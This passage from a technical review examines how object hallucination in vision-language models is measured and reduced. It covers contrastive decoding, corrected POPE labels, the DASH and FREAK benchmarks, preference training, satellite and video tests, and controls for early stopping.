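| Self-Aug | 31.2 → 30.6 | 35.3 → 38.3 | 40.8 → 36.4 | 32.3 → 30.3 |

HALMES beat constant contrast in all ten comparisons on COCO and in seven of ten on AMBER. Its advantage over using no contrast is less clear. With Qwen3-VL on AMBER, all five combinations produced flawed descriptions more often than either ordinary decoding rule. On COCO, three of the five beat beam search, by at most nine descriptions out of 500, although all five invented a smaller share of the objects they mentioned. The detector was trained on COCO pictures and CHAIR's word list, which probably helps it on the COCO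 test.

Results with InternVL3.5 were more favourable. On AMBER, VCD with HALMES lowered the rate from 34.3% under nucleus sampling to 28.0% and raised coverage from 52.5% to 54.9%. Beam search's low COCO rate with this model is weak evidence of reduced hallucination, because its descriptions named only 37% of the real objects, compared with 67% under nucleus sampling.

Hu and colleagues don't include greedy decoding, the baseline that had beaten the contrastive methods in the earlier tests. On a separate set of AMBER pictures, the share of Qwen3-VL's descriptions with an invented object ranged from 31% to 49%, depending on how the team set the thresholds. A detector trained on one model raised false alarms about a third of the time on the other.

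## 2025 to 2026: corrected labels, harder images and other domains

Much of the evidence so far comes from COCO photographs and LLaVA-1.5, a model released in 2023. In 2025 and 2026, researchers corrected the labels used in POPE, collected images that newer models get wrong, and tried related methods on satellite images and video.

### Correcting POPE's labels

POPE takes its answers from COCO's labels, so a labelling error can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, had two people re-examine all 500 photographs and agree on whether each object was visible, absent or a borderline case. They then corrected the wrong answers and dropped the borderline questions. The table shows the results in percent.

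| POPE's answer | Correct | Wrong | Borderline |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" (same in all versions) | 76.9 | 9.3 | 13.8 |
| "No", random | 98.4 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| "No", popular | 93.0 | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| "No", adversarial | 90.5 | 2.2 | 7.3 |

Most of the wrong "yes" labels involve lookalikes, such as a scooter labelled as a motorcycle or parsley labelled as broccoli. The wrong "no" labels involve things that are easy to miss, such as a person behind glass or a strip of carrot in coleslaw. A typical borderline case is whether a teddy bear counts as a bear.

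Because the errors are concentrated among the "yes" labels, the original benchmark favours models that answer "yes" more often. A model that correctly answers "no" when asked about a motorcycle loses a point if the label is wrongly "yes". Neuhaus and Hein tested 17 open models on both sets of labels. The 26-billion-parameter InternVL2.5, which answered "yes" to 54.0% of the original questions, dropped from first place to tenth by average F1. The 78-billion version, with a yes rate of 43.7%, rose from twelfth to second. Small changes in score were enough to reorder the models because their original scores all lay between 85.7% and 90.1%.

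None of the 17 used contrastive decoding, but the new labels cast doubt on part of VCD's gain. In the greedy-decoding tests described earlier, VCD raised the share of objects labeled present that LLaVA-1.5 confirmed from 76.3% to 85.0%. Neuhaus and Hein found that only 76.9% of those objects were clearly present, so at least 8 of the 85 points with VCD came from objects that were absent or borderline. POPE counted these answers as correct. Some of the original 76.3% may also have come from such objects, so only a rerun with the new labels could show how much of the gain is real.

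### Reading the answer

A POPE score also depends on how a program turns the model's output into "yes" or "no". *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) compares four methods. On the adversarial questions, LLaVA-1.5's F1 was 76.1% when the program compared the scores of one fixed pair of tokens, and 82.2% with each of the other three methods.

Changing the model can cause worse problems. Two of the methods use token numbers from LLaVA-1.5's vocabulary, but Qwen2-VL has a different vocabulary. One gave Qwen2-VL an F1 score of 66.7%, the result of always saying "yes", and the other gave it 0%. Reading the model's written answer gave 84.6%. For InstructBLIP, reading the written answer was the method that failed, giving 66.7% instead of 81.8%.

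The paper also lists gains of 0.7 to 10.8 points that other papers report for LLaVA-1.5 on the adversarial questions. None of those papers states how the answers were read, so a gap of a few points between two of them may have nothing to do with hallucination. This doesn't show that any of the methods fails, and a comparison within one paper can still be fair if both runs read the answers the same way.

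### Searching the web for misleading pictures

Good labels don't make POPE's photographs any harder. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, searched ReLAION-5B, a collection of web images, for pictures in which a model reports an object that isn't there. They did this for 380 objects and three open models, PaliGemma and two versions of LLaVA-NeXT:

1. A language model writes 50 descriptions of scenes that might suggest the object without containing it, such as sheet music for a cello.
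2. An image generator turns each description into a picture, then adjusts its input to make the picture more misleading.
3. The program finds 20 real images similar to each generated one. It keeps those in which the vision-language model says "yes" and an object detector finds nothing.
4. It looks for 50 further images similar to each of these, and groups the ones that also fool the model.

The second step minimises

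loss = −log p("yes" | picture) − log(1 − d)

where d is the detector's confidence that the object is in the picture. The first term favours pictures that make the model say "yes". The second stops the generator from simply drawing the object. A simpler version of the search skips this step and uses the written descriptions directly.

Together the two versions found more than 950,000 images in about 19,000 groups. PaliGemma wrongly reported a sausage in pictures of baobab trees and a leopard in pictures of beads, perhaps because some beads have a leopard pattern. It also reported a ptarmigan, a mountain bird, on bare mountainsides. The team suspects that the model learned this association from place names like Ptarmigan Peak, which would be an unusual language prior.

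People checked a sample of 10 images per object for PaliGemma and found the object in only 5.2% of them. They also checked the 137 POPE questions on which PaliGemma had supposedly hallucinated an object, and found that the object was in the image in 25.5% of cases.

Augustin and colleagues then built a benchmark, DASH-B, from images that also fooled two stronger models, Qwen2-VL 72B and Llama 3.2 Vision 11B. It covers 70 objects, with 1,341 checked images that don't contain the object in question and a matching set that do. The table shows percentages.

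| Model | "No" for absent objects, POPE | "No" for absent objects, DASH-B | Accuracy, DASH-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 (3B) | 97.3 | 40.9 | 68.9 |
| Ovis2 (8B) | 94.9 | 44.8 | 71.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 95.8 | 60.1 | 75.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | – | 76.7 | 86.3 |

The scores are low partly because every image without the object was chosen for having already fooled two good models, so they aren't error rates for ordinary photographs. Still, they show that a model can score nearly perfectly on POPE and consistently make the same kind of mistake on other images.

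The team also tried a remedy, using imitation training without preference pairs to teach PaliGemma to answer "no" to misleading images and "yes" to images that contained the object. On DASH-B, the share of absent objects it rejected rose from 26.4% to 45.9%, and it recognised slightly more of the objects that were present. Its accuracy on POPE fell from 87.2% to 86.4%, so POPE alone would have made the training look mildly harmful.

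### Ordinary pictures with one strange detail

Yin, Liang and colleagues (2026) generated the misleading pictures in *FREAK*. For each picture, a language model named an object, a normal feature of it and an abnormal one. An image generator drew the object with the normal feature, and an editing program changed that feature to the abnormal one. For example, one traffic light has red at the bottom and green at the top. People removed unrealistic or repetitive pictures and checked the questions, leaving 1,786 images and 1,799 questions.

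Of the questions, 1,000 are multiple-choice. The options are the true answer, the answer that common sense suggests, another wrong answer, and "The correct answer is not listed". The team asks each of these questions six times, with the first three options in a different order each time. The remaining questions are open-ended, and a language model grades the answers.

| | Accuracy (%) | Common-sense answers (%) |
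|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | 86.7 | 7.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.5 | 40.3 |
| OpenAI o3 | 43.0 | 43.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 42.0 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (72B) | 39.4 | 46.8 |
| InternVL3 (78B) | 39.3 | 48.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 29.9 | 55.6 |

These models are from 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger ones. Counting was the hardest task, with no model scoring above 25%, although over 90% of the counting questions involve fewer than six things. Asking models to reason in writing before answering usually lowered their scores. Qwen2.5-VL, for example, fell from 39.4% to 33.4%.

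To measure the effect of the strange detail, the team ran a control experiment that used some of the multiple-choice questions with both the edited picture and the normal one. Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters answered 86.0% correctly for the normal pictures and 34.3% for the edited ones. Even when a model got the edited picture wrong, switching from the normal picture to the edited one raised the probability of the right answer more than that of any other option, so the model had detected some of the change, but too little to alter its answer.

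Contrastive decoding should, in principle, work well on images with a strange detail. A normal version of the picture would be ideal for the contrast branch, because subtracting its scores would leave the effect of the detail. But users don't have that version. Adding noise might hide the detail and have a similar effect, or it might hide everything else too. The main experiments in *DASH* and *FREAK* don't include contrastive decoding, so whether it helps on such images is still unknown.

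### Preference training in released models

DASH-B includes one comparison that involves preference training. The developers of InternVL2.5 released some sizes of the model both with and without MPO (mixed preference optimisation), which they designed mainly to improve reasoning. The table combines percentages from Neuhaus and Hein with those from Augustin and colleagues. The "yes" rates for RePOPE are calculated from the published counts.

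| Model | "Yes" for absent objects, RePOPE | "Yes" for present objects, RePOPE | "Yes" for absent objects, DASH-B | "Yes" for present objects, DASH-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5 (8B) | 13.1 | 97.8 | 52.8 | 96.2 |
| with MPO | 14.4 | 98.2 | 57.7 | 96.4 |
| InternVL2.5 (26B) | 13.9 | 99.0 | 42.7 | 97.8 |
| with MPO | 20.6 | 99.8 | 45.2 | 97.4 |

Both models with MPO invented objects more often on both tests. This suggests that preference training that doesn't target invented objects can make a model more inclined to say "yes". The result doesn't show how well methods such as RLAIF-V work, since their preference pairs specifically target invented objects.

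The developers of MiniCPM-V, another open series, have used RLAIF-V itself. A model from that series with only 4 billion parameters scored 41.4% on FREAK, nearly as high as GPT-4.1, but Yin and colleagues had no version without preference training to compare it with. A developer's use of a method is evidence that it is practical at the scale of a real product, but doesn't show how many errors it prevents for users.

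### Newer and larger base models

If a method corrects a weakness that better models no longer have, its gains should shrink as models improve. Contrastive decoding has had mostly discouraging results on newer models, as in Bendre and colleagues' captioning tests on Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.

*SDCD* (2026), which proposes another contrastive method, describes Qwen2.5-VL as extremely conservative. With regular decoding on the random COCO questions, the model's precision was 98.4% and its recall 64.5%, which implies that it answered "yes" only about 33% of the time. Any method that makes it answer "yes" more often would therefore tend to raise its accuracy. The corrected labels make Qwen2.5-VL look less conservative. If only 76.9% of the objects originally labelled as present are clearly visible, the model may have found up to 84% of those.

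On LLaVA-1.5, *SDCD* reports 82.9% accuracy for regular decoding, 84.9% for VCD and 85.9% for its own method. All three are below the 87.1% given earlier for greedy decoding alone.

Cho and Kim (2025), in *Revisit What You See*, provide data that help explain why contrast might do little for Qwen2.5-VL. They had the 7-billion-parameter version describe 500 COCO photographs with greedy decoding, and found 190 places where it named an absent object. At each place they recorded the highest score among the real objects and the highest among the absent ones, then removed the image and measured again. These are the averages:

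| | With image | Without image | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best real object | 32.00 | 30.26 | 1.74 |
| Best absent object | 36.44 | 35.23 | 1.21 |

Cho and Kim call these probabilities, but their size suggests that they are logits. If so, removing the image lowered the real objects' scores slightly more, as contrastive decoding requires. But the absent object led by 4.44, and a contrast with the image-free run at α = 1 would reduce that lead only to 3.91. Closing the gap would take an α of more than 8. Even then, the usual plausibility constraint would exclude a word 4.44 below the leader. Averages can hide individual cases that contrast would fix, but it looks unable to correct the typical error here.

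Even between two sizes of the same model, the benefit can change a great deal. In the five-option test by Chen and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 with 13 billion parameters scored 87.2% without contrast, compared with 71.1% for the 7-billion version. The gains, in percentage points, were:

| Method | LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | LLaVA-1.5 (13B) |
|---|---|---|
| VCD | −1.9 | −2.1 |
| ICD | +6.4 | +0.5 |
| SID | +10.4 | +5.8 |
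| AvisC | +12.0 | +3.8 |

The larger model started with fewer errors, but SID removed a larger share of them, 45% compared with 36% for the smaller model. ICD's benefit almost disappeared on the larger model in both absolute and relative terms.

Other kinds of intervention also have small effects on newer models. *SAVAA* (2026) compares methods that increase a model's attention to the image. On POPE's random questions, Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters scored 93.2% without any of them and between 92.8% and 93.2% with them. On the popular questions, three earlier methods left its accuracy unchanged or lowered it by up to 1.3 points. Across both sets of questions, the changes in InternVL3.5's accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 1.4.

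*See Different, Think Better* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2-VL on altered images and reports changes of +0.40, +0.07 and −0.34 points on POPE's random, popular and adversarial questions. The largest change is about 12 answers out of 3,000. With accuracy around 90% and so many doubtful labels, there is little room left to measure an improvement on POPE.

Preference training has held up better on descriptions. In the AMBER results given earlier, OPA-DPO cut the share of flawed descriptions by 22 or 23 percentage points on both LLaVA-1.5 and the newer Qwen3-VL. Relative to the starting rate, the drop was 63% for LLaVA-1.5 and 37% for Qwen3-VL. DA-DPO removed about a quarter of the flawed descriptions from both LLaVA-1.5 and the newer LLaVA-OneVision. These comparisons mix different experiments, but they give no sign that the benefit disappears with a better base model.

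### Satellite images

Objects in satellite images are small and seen from above, and the images vary in resolution and type. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2026) wrote or collected 2,023 questions about such images for *RSHallu*. Some questions are about objects, and others are about the type of scene or image. Many are misleading, such as one about the position of a ship in an image that has no ship.

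They tried three kinds of remedy. The first changes decoding by blending the final layer's word scores with those of other late layers that attend more to the image. The second changes the prompt, adding either a warning that the question may refer to things that aren't in the image or an instruction to describe the image first. The third is fine-tuning without preference pairs, on 30,000 question-and-answer pairs, half of them misleading.

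The table gives the percentage of answers free of hallucination before any remedy, and the gain from each remedy in percentage points. GeoChat and VHM are models specialised for satellite images. The decoding gains are for greedy decoding.

| Model | Start | Decoding | Warning | Warning and description | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoChat | 40.4 | +2.6 | – | – | – |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 50.1 | +0.7 | +6.9 | +10.8 | – |
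| VHM | 60.6 | +1.6 | +5.1 | +4.6 | – |
| Qwen2-VL | 70.4 | – | +4.2 | +4.2 | +6.9 |

The abstract describes the largest gain as 21.63 percentage points, but this is the relative increase from 50.1% to 60.9%.

A one-paragraph warning thus improved results more than the change to decoding wherever the team tested both. On Qwen2-VL, it produced more than half the improvement that fine-tuning did. The benchmark suits the warning unusually well because it contains many trick questions, and a model would improve on those simply by treating more questions as tricks.

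The grading is another weak point. Zhou and colleagues used Qwen-VL-Max to judge these answers, which had also written the fine-tuning data. It rated 60.6% of VHM's answers as free of hallucination, while human experts put the figure at 68.3% on a sample of 300. The same model judged every remedy, so a constant error would cancel out in comparisons between them, but gains of one or two points are hard to trust.

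### Video

A model that describes a video can invent actions as well as objects. *Mitigating Object and Action Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Self-Augmented Contrastive Alignment* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called SANTA, which starts with a video that has a human-checked or detailed caption. The model writes a second caption while a filter blocks the words for the correct objects and actions, along with their synonyms. The model has to use its next most likely words instead, so the second caption contains the mistakes it is most likely to make.

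Despite the word "contrastive" in the title, SANTA neither subtracts scores during decoding nor uses DPO. It trains the model's internal representation of the video to be closer to the true caption than to the false ones:

loss = −log { φ(video, true) / [φ(video, true) + Σ φ(video, false)] }

where φ grows exponentially with the similarity of the two representations and the sum runs over the false captions. Similar terms match individual objects and actions with the phrases that describe them.

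The team trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-Video on about 43,000 videos and compared SANTA with two methods first developed for still images, DeCo and HALVA. The first three columns of results are for captions of the whole video, and the last is for VidHal, a multiple-choice test. All are percentages.

| Method | Invented objects | Invented actions | Coverage of objects | VidHal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
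| LLaVA-Video | 79.4 | 76.5 | 52.1 | 83.7 |
| Imitation of the captions | 72.0 | 67.6 | 49.7 | 51.0 |
| DeCo | 74.2 | 73.4 | 46.6 | 83.8 |
| HALVA | 78.9 | 75.0 | 50.5 | 80.4 |
| SANTA | 69.6 | 64.5 | 57.2 | 86.1 |

The reported rates of invented objects are too high, because the scoring program requires exact word matches and counts synonyms as errors. Comparisons between the rates are still informative. HALVA barely reduced invented objects in video captions and lowered accuracy on VidHal. DeCo reduced invented objects more, but its captions also mentioned fewer of the real objects.

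Imitating the training captions accounts for about three-quarters of SANTA's reduction in invented objects, though imitation alone ruined the model's multiple-choice answers. Some of the reduction may reflect wording closer to the reference captions, which scores better under exact matching.

Chang and colleagues also applied SANTA to Qwen2.5-VL, with mixed results. For whole-video captions, the object F1 score fell from 44.3% to 42.1% with exact matching, but rose from 60.9% to 65.5% with the team's own version of the measure, which allows for synonyms and gives distinctive words more weight. On LLaVA-Video, the same scores had risen by 10.2 and 8.8 points.

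## 2026: whether fewer errors mean fewer objects named

A description that names fewer objects has fewer chances to be wrong. REVERSE, a fine-tuned version of LLaVA-1.5, is an extreme case. In a comparison by Compagnoni and colleagues, 10.2% of its AMBER descriptions contained an invented object, compared with 35.0% for the base model. But REVERSE named 26.9% of the real objects, while the base model named 51.7%.

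Naming fewer objects can also lower the share of mentioned objects that are invented, because models tend to invent objects late in a description. If every mention were equally likely to be wrong, stopping halfway would leave this share unchanged on average. Suppose a description names a sink, a tap, a sponge, a plate and an invented knife, so that one object in five is wrong. If the description stops after the tap, none is wrong, but the sponge and the plate are missing too. Both CHAIR rates can therefore improve without the model using the picture any better.

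### Earlier stopping and equal length

Yue, Zhang and Jin (2024), in *Less is More*, reduced hallucination by training a model to stop sooner. A model finishes an answer by choosing a special end-of-text token. In ordinary imitation training, every position where the example continues lowers that token's probability. Very detailed examples can therefore teach a model to keep writing after it has covered everything it can make out. Yue and colleagues left the end token out of the calculation at those positions:

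p(w) = exp(z(w)) / Σ exp(z(u)), summed over all tokens u except the end token

Training with this loss shortened the average description by the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 from 101 to 76 words. The share of descriptions with an invented object fell from 50.0% to 36.8%, and recall (the share of real objects named) fell from 77.1% to 74.3%. Yue and colleagues called the drop in recall a "beneficial compromise". They also tried cutting descriptions off after a fixed share of their words, which either reduced errors less or lowered recall more. With MiniGPT-v2, another open model, descriptions also became shorter, but recall did not fall.

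In *Toward a Stable, Fair, and Comprehensive Evaluation of Object Hallucination*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to make comparisons fairer by holding description length constant. They gave 12 models 25 prompts each and plotted the share of invented objects against average description length. The share rose with length in every model, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.99. Their method, LeHaCE, fits a straight line to these points and uses it to estimate each model's error rate at a chosen length. InstructBLIP had the lowest rate of the 12 at 20 words, at 2.4%, but at 80 words its rate was 10.6% and five models had lower rates.

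Coverage is a more direct control than length. In *Visual Attention Never Fades*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested PAI, which strengthens the model's attention to the whole image. PAI raised the share of LLaVA-1.5's mentioned objects that were real from 84.7% to 90.6%, but lowered recall from 79.5% to 72.4%. Their own method, which strengthens attention only to image tokens that have just become more relevant, raised the share of real objects to 87.7% and recall to 80.0%, so reducing errors doesn't have to reduce recall.

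*Adaptive Residual-Update Steering for Low-Overhead Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) compares only settings that keep at least 95% of the base model's recall. This limit excludes extreme cases such as REVERSE, but it is loose. The model that Yue and colleagues trained to stop sooner would have passed, since it kept 96% of its recall. Its rate of flawed descriptions fell by 26% in relative terms.

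### Six methods that act during generation

In September 2026, Fazli and colleagues measured both errors and coverage for six methods. VCD and M3ID use contrastive decoding, AGLA and CAAC adjust attention to the image, and CEI and AFTER modify the model's internal states. Each table cell gives the percentage of descriptions with an invented object, then the recall, for 500 COCO pictures. All three models have about 7 billion parameters.

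| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-NeXT | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 46.6 / 79.6 | 33.0 / 64.7 | 50.8 / 75.7 |
| VCD | 53.8 / 80.0 | 42.6 / 69.9 | 59.2 / 74.8 |
| M3ID | 56.2 / 82.2 | 40.8 / 65.2 | 69.8 / 74.0 |
| AGLA | 55.2 / 78.2 | 29.6 / 59.4 | 51.0 / 72.4 |
| CAAC | 38.2 / 74.4 | 30.0 / 64.8 | 38.6 / 72.8 |
| CEI | 31.0 / 68.6 | 30.6 / 64.5 | 30.4 / 69.2 |
| AFTER | 39.6 / 76.5 | 25.8 / 62.9 | 30.6 / 69.4 |

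Errors fell in ten of the 18 combinations of method and model, and recall also fell in nine of those ten. The exception is CAAC with LLaVA-NeXT, where recall rose by a tenth of a point. Fazli and colleagues call a drop in both errors and recall "risk suppression", meaning that the model makes fewer claims instead of better ones.

They report a correlation between errors and coverage of 0.73 on CHAIR and 0.70 on AMBER. Both figures come from LLaVA-NeXT alone, and with only seven points each, neither is quite statistically significant by the usual standard. The same calculation with the published CHAIR results gives 0.90 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.79 for InstructBLIP. On AMBER, it gives 0.77 for LLaVA-1.5 but only 0.20 for InstructBLIP.

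With both LLaVA models, the two contrastive methods, VCD and M3ID, instead increased both errors and recall on CHAIR. Fazli and colleagues suggest that contrast makes the model describe too much. That doesn't fit the InstructBLIP results, where both methods increased errors but slightly reduced recall. *FADE* (2026) also reports that VCD raised the share of LLaVA-1.5 descriptions with errors from 49.8% to 58.6%.

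The test of M3ID may have been unfair. Fazli and colleagues set λ, which controls how fast the contrast grows, to 0.2, ten times the best value in the original study. If λ works the same way in both programs, the contrast strength exceeds 6 after ten tokens.

AFTER with LLaVA-1.5 is the clearest exception on AMBER. It lowered the share of flawed descriptions from 31.3% to 30.3% and raised coverage from 48.7% to 51.4%, but its developers had fitted part of the method on AMBER data.

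### Multiple-choice questions

Fazli and colleagues also tested whether the six methods help with tasks where a vague answer brings no advantage. They used MMStar, which has 1,500 multiple-choice questions, 250 in each of six categories, and whose makers removed questions that a model could answer without the picture. In the category for fine details, accuracy rose by more than one percentage point in only two of the 18 combinations of method and model, M3ID with LLaVA-1.5 and CEI with LLaVA-NeXT. It fell in 14. Across all six categories, no method improved the average of more than one model.

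This is good evidence that the methods don't make the models better at reading pictures in general, but weaker evidence that they do harm. One percentage point in a category is two or three questions, and the base models got only 32% to 34% of all questions right, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. With AGLA, LLaVA-1.5 gained 6.4 points in mathematics and lost 10.4 in science, where it ended at 14.8%, well below guessing. Such swings may depend more on how a model picks a letter than on what it recognises.

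None of these results shows how much coverage a model should lose for a given reduction in errors. AFTER cut the share of InstructBLIP's object mentions that were invented from 15.9% to 7.6%, and recall fell by 6.3 points. Whether that is a good result depends on how far the base model's share of invented mentions would fall if it lost the same amount of recall by some trivial means.

### Making the base model stop early

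*Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (Lee, November 2026) compares errors with the number of objects named in four public, preference-trained versions of the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. RLAIF-V and CSR were trained on scored samples of their own text, CHAIR-DPO was rewarded for low CHAIR scores, and HA-DPO was trained on GPT-4's corrections.

The trivial way to shorten a description is to add a constant b to the logit of the end-of-text token at every step. Suppose the description has just finished a sentence about the sink. The token that would begin the next sentence has a logit of 12, and the end-of-text token has 10, so greedy decoding continues. With b = 3, the end-of-text token's logit rises to 13 and the description stops. The constant doesn't depend on the picture and doesn't change any word before the stop.

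With greedy decoding, this control needs only a single run. The text before the stop is the same for every positive value of b, so the scores recorded in that run show where each value would end the description. Plotting the error rate against recall for these values gives the base model's stopping curve.

Let H be the share of object mentions that are invented. Lee defines three quantities:

raw gain = H(base model) − H(trained model)

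stopping-controlled gain = H(base model stopped at the trained model's recall) − H(trained model)

stopping share = 1 − stopping-controlled gain / raw gain

CHAIR-DPO lowered H from 14.39% to 3.90%, a drop of 10.49 points, but it also lowered recall from 80.5% to 65.1%. When the base model stopped early enough to reach the same recall, its H was about 6.3%, which is 2.39 points above CHAIR-DPO's. Stopping the base model early would therefore have achieved about 77% of the improvement (the stopping share, 1 − 2.39/10.49).

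Lee chose b on one half of the pictures and compared the models on the other half, to avoid fitting b to the test pictures. The table gives the raw gain and then the gain that remains at equal recall, both in percentage points, with the stopping share in brackets. The two COCO sets have 500 different pictures each.

| Model | COCO, first set | COCO, second set | AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 11.00 → 4.26 (61%) | 11.86 → 4.99 (58%) | 4.46 → 3.58 (20%) |
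| CHAIR-DPO | 10.49 → 2.39 (77%) | 11.84 → 4.61 (61%) | 4.39 → 1.56 (64%) |
| CSR | 8.90 → 1.28 (86%) | 9.62 → 2.46 (74%) | 3.09 → −0.10 (103%) |
| HA-DPO | 2.32 → −1.49 | 4.18 → 1.09 | 0.89 → −0.14 |

RLAIF-V keeps the most gain after accounting for early stopping. Its coverage on AMBER dropped by only 1.8 points, so early stopping explains little of its gain there. CHAIR-DPO also keeps a measurable gain on all three sets, though the size of that gain nearly doubles between two random samples of COCO pictures. CSR keeps a small gain on COCO and none on AMBER. HA-DPO's raw gain is so small that the share explained by early stopping means little, and none of its remaining gains differs clearly from zero.

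Without training, the base model can do better than it does with early stopping. When Lee asked it to describe each picture "briefly" instead of "in detail", H fell from 14.4% to 11.5%, while recall dropped only from 80.5% to 79.0%. Early stopping gives an H of 13.2% at that recall. The gain from training might therefore look smaller against a prompt-based control, but the brief prompt gives only one point, and its recall is above that of all four trained models.

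### Why equal length hides the effect

Lee repeated the comparison at equal length instead of equal recall. Early stopping then reproduced only 0% to 24% of the gain. The trained models still write long descriptions, so stopping the base model at the same length barely shortens its output. RLAIF-V's descriptions averaged 93 words, slightly more than the base model's 90, but named only 2.2 different kinds of object, compared with the base model's 3.2.

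Between 57% and 65% of object mentions in these COCO descriptions were repeats of objects already named. Repeating a real object lowers the share of mentions that are wrong without removing any errors. If a description mentions a sink twice and an invented knife once, a third of the mentions are wrong. If it mentions the sink five times, the share falls to a sixth, although the description still names the same two objects.

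At equal recall, the trained models repeat themselves more than the early-stopped base model, so part of their remaining advantage could come from this dilution. Lee's appendix gives the figures needed to check this. Each cell in the table below gives the trained model's figure, then the figure for the base model stopped at about the same recall. The number of invented mentions per description is calculated from the published rates.

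| Model | Words | Object mentions | Invented mentions | Descriptions with an invention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 93 / 52 | 5.5 / 4.6 | 0.19 / 0.35 | 14.8 / 22.4 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 78 / 48 | 5.9 / 4.2 | 0.23 / 0.26 | 14.0 / 18.6 |
| CSR | 75 / 49 | 6.2 / 4.3 | 0.34 / 0.29 | 21.0 / 20.0 |
| HA-DPO | 84 / 67 | 7.2 / 5.8 | 0.87 / 0.61 | 38.6 / 34.6 |

RLAIF-V keeps its advantage, with about half as many invented mentions as the early-stopped base model. CHAIR-DPO keeps a smaller but still visible advantage. CSR loses its advantage, as its descriptions contain slightly more invented mentions than those of a base model that names the same share of real objects. CSR's lower error rate at equal recall therefore seems to come from mentioning the same real objects repeatedly.

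Several papers use output length to show that their gains are genuine. *Hallucination Mitigation for Large Vision-Language Models via Implicit Feature Stabilization* (2026) reports nearly unchanged output lengths and concludes that its method doesn't work by truncating responses. That conclusion is fair, but RLAIF-V's descriptions show that a model can name fewer objects without writing less. The 2026 paper's separate figures for object recall are a better check.

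*Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* describes a method that cut the average description from 61 to 30 words and lowered recall from 78% to 70%. When both versions were limited to 64 tokens, the share of descriptions with an invented object still fell from 28.0% to 21.5%. But under this limit the base model wrote 50 words and the modified one 28, so the control doesn't equalise length or coverage.

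Comparing the two CHAIR rates can also hint at whether descriptions name fewer objects. In *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), the share of descriptions with an invented object fell from 53.0% to 29.0%, while the share of mentioned objects that were invented fell only from 15.3% to 13.6%. Either the descriptions mentioned fewer objects, or the errors became concentrated in fewer descriptions. Average length fell from 96 to 88 words, but this isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

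### Where the missing objects went

If a trained model named fewer objects only because it stopped too soon, making it write more should recover the missing objects. Lee tested this by subtracting up to 10 from the end token's logit. In settings where fewer than 5% of descriptions reached the 512-token limit, RLAIF-V recovered 2% of its lost recall on COCO, CSR 4% and CHAIR-DPO 9%. On AMBER, the figures were 17%, 8% and 24%.

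The models wrote longer descriptions. CHAIR-DPO's grew from 78 to 117 words, but only 38 of the 989 added object mentions named a new kind of object. In one case, RLAIF-V added a closing sentence about a bride and groom enjoying their cake to a description that already mentioned the people and the cake. HA-DPO recovered a larger share of its loss, 58%, but its loss was much smaller.

Preference training has therefore changed which objects these models name, and they don't lose objects by stopping early. The stopping share measures how much of a gain early stopping could reproduce, not how much it caused, and Lee makes no causal claim.

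Lee also tested the image's role more directly, by measuring how much each trained model raised or lowered the log-probability of object words in the base model's own descriptions. These descriptions contained 3,177 correct object mentions and 534 invented ones. RLAIF-V lowered the correct ones by 2.70 on average and the invented ones by 6.92, a difference of 4.21. With a different picture as input, the difference shrank to 0.85, so most of RLAIF-V's preference for real objects depends on the picture.

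For CHAIR-DPO the difference was 0.52 with either picture, so its training seems to have made typical hallucinations less likely whatever the picture shows. CSR and HA-DPO showed no positive dependence on the picture either. The test uses the base model's wording, which a trained model might never produce, but RLAIF-V stands out both here and in the comparison at equal recall.

Lee also combined the two families of methods by running RLAIF-V with VCD and greedy decoding. Recall hardly changed, going from 68.4% to 68.1%, but the share of invented mentions rose from 3.4% to 5.1%.

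### Answering "no" more often

On yes/no questions, saying "yes" less often is the counterpart of naming fewer objects. RLAIF-V lowered the base model's yes rate on POPE's random questions from 40.6% to 33.5%, and its accuracy from 88.4% to 82.8%. The base model already said "yes" too rarely, so saying it even less often made it less accurate.

To see whether anything else had changed, Lee added a constant to the base model's log-odds of "yes" so that its yes rate matched that of each trained model, much as Bendre and colleagues had done for contrastive decoding. The shifted base model's accuracy was within 0.8 points of the trained model's in all 12 comparisons, and the two gave the same answer to at least 94% of the questions. Even RLAIF-V, which makes better use of the picture when writing descriptions, showed no sign of doing so when answering these yes-or-no questions. Accuracy on MMStar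 didn't change significantly for any of the four models.

### Putting objects back

On COCO, the base model's descriptions of the same pictures name about half of the real objects that RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR miss. Lee used this for a repair that needs no training. The base model and the trained model each describe the picture. For each kind of object that only the base model names, a program checks the probability the base model gave the object's first token when writing it. If that probability exceeds a threshold, which is about 28% for RLAIF-V, the program appends a sentence such as "There is also a handbag in the image." to the trained model's description.

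Lee set the thresholds on the first COCO set, aiming to match the base model's recall, and applied them unchanged to the second. The error rate here counts each kind of object once per description, so repeating a correct object doesn't lower it.

| Model | Recall, before → after | Invented kinds of object (%), before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 80.1 | 26.9 |
| RLAIF-V | 66.4 → 79.2 | 8.4 → 21.6 |
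| CHAIR-DPO | 64.6 → 79.5 | 7.6 → 25.0 |
| CSR | 64.7 → 79.7 | 12.2 → 25.8 |

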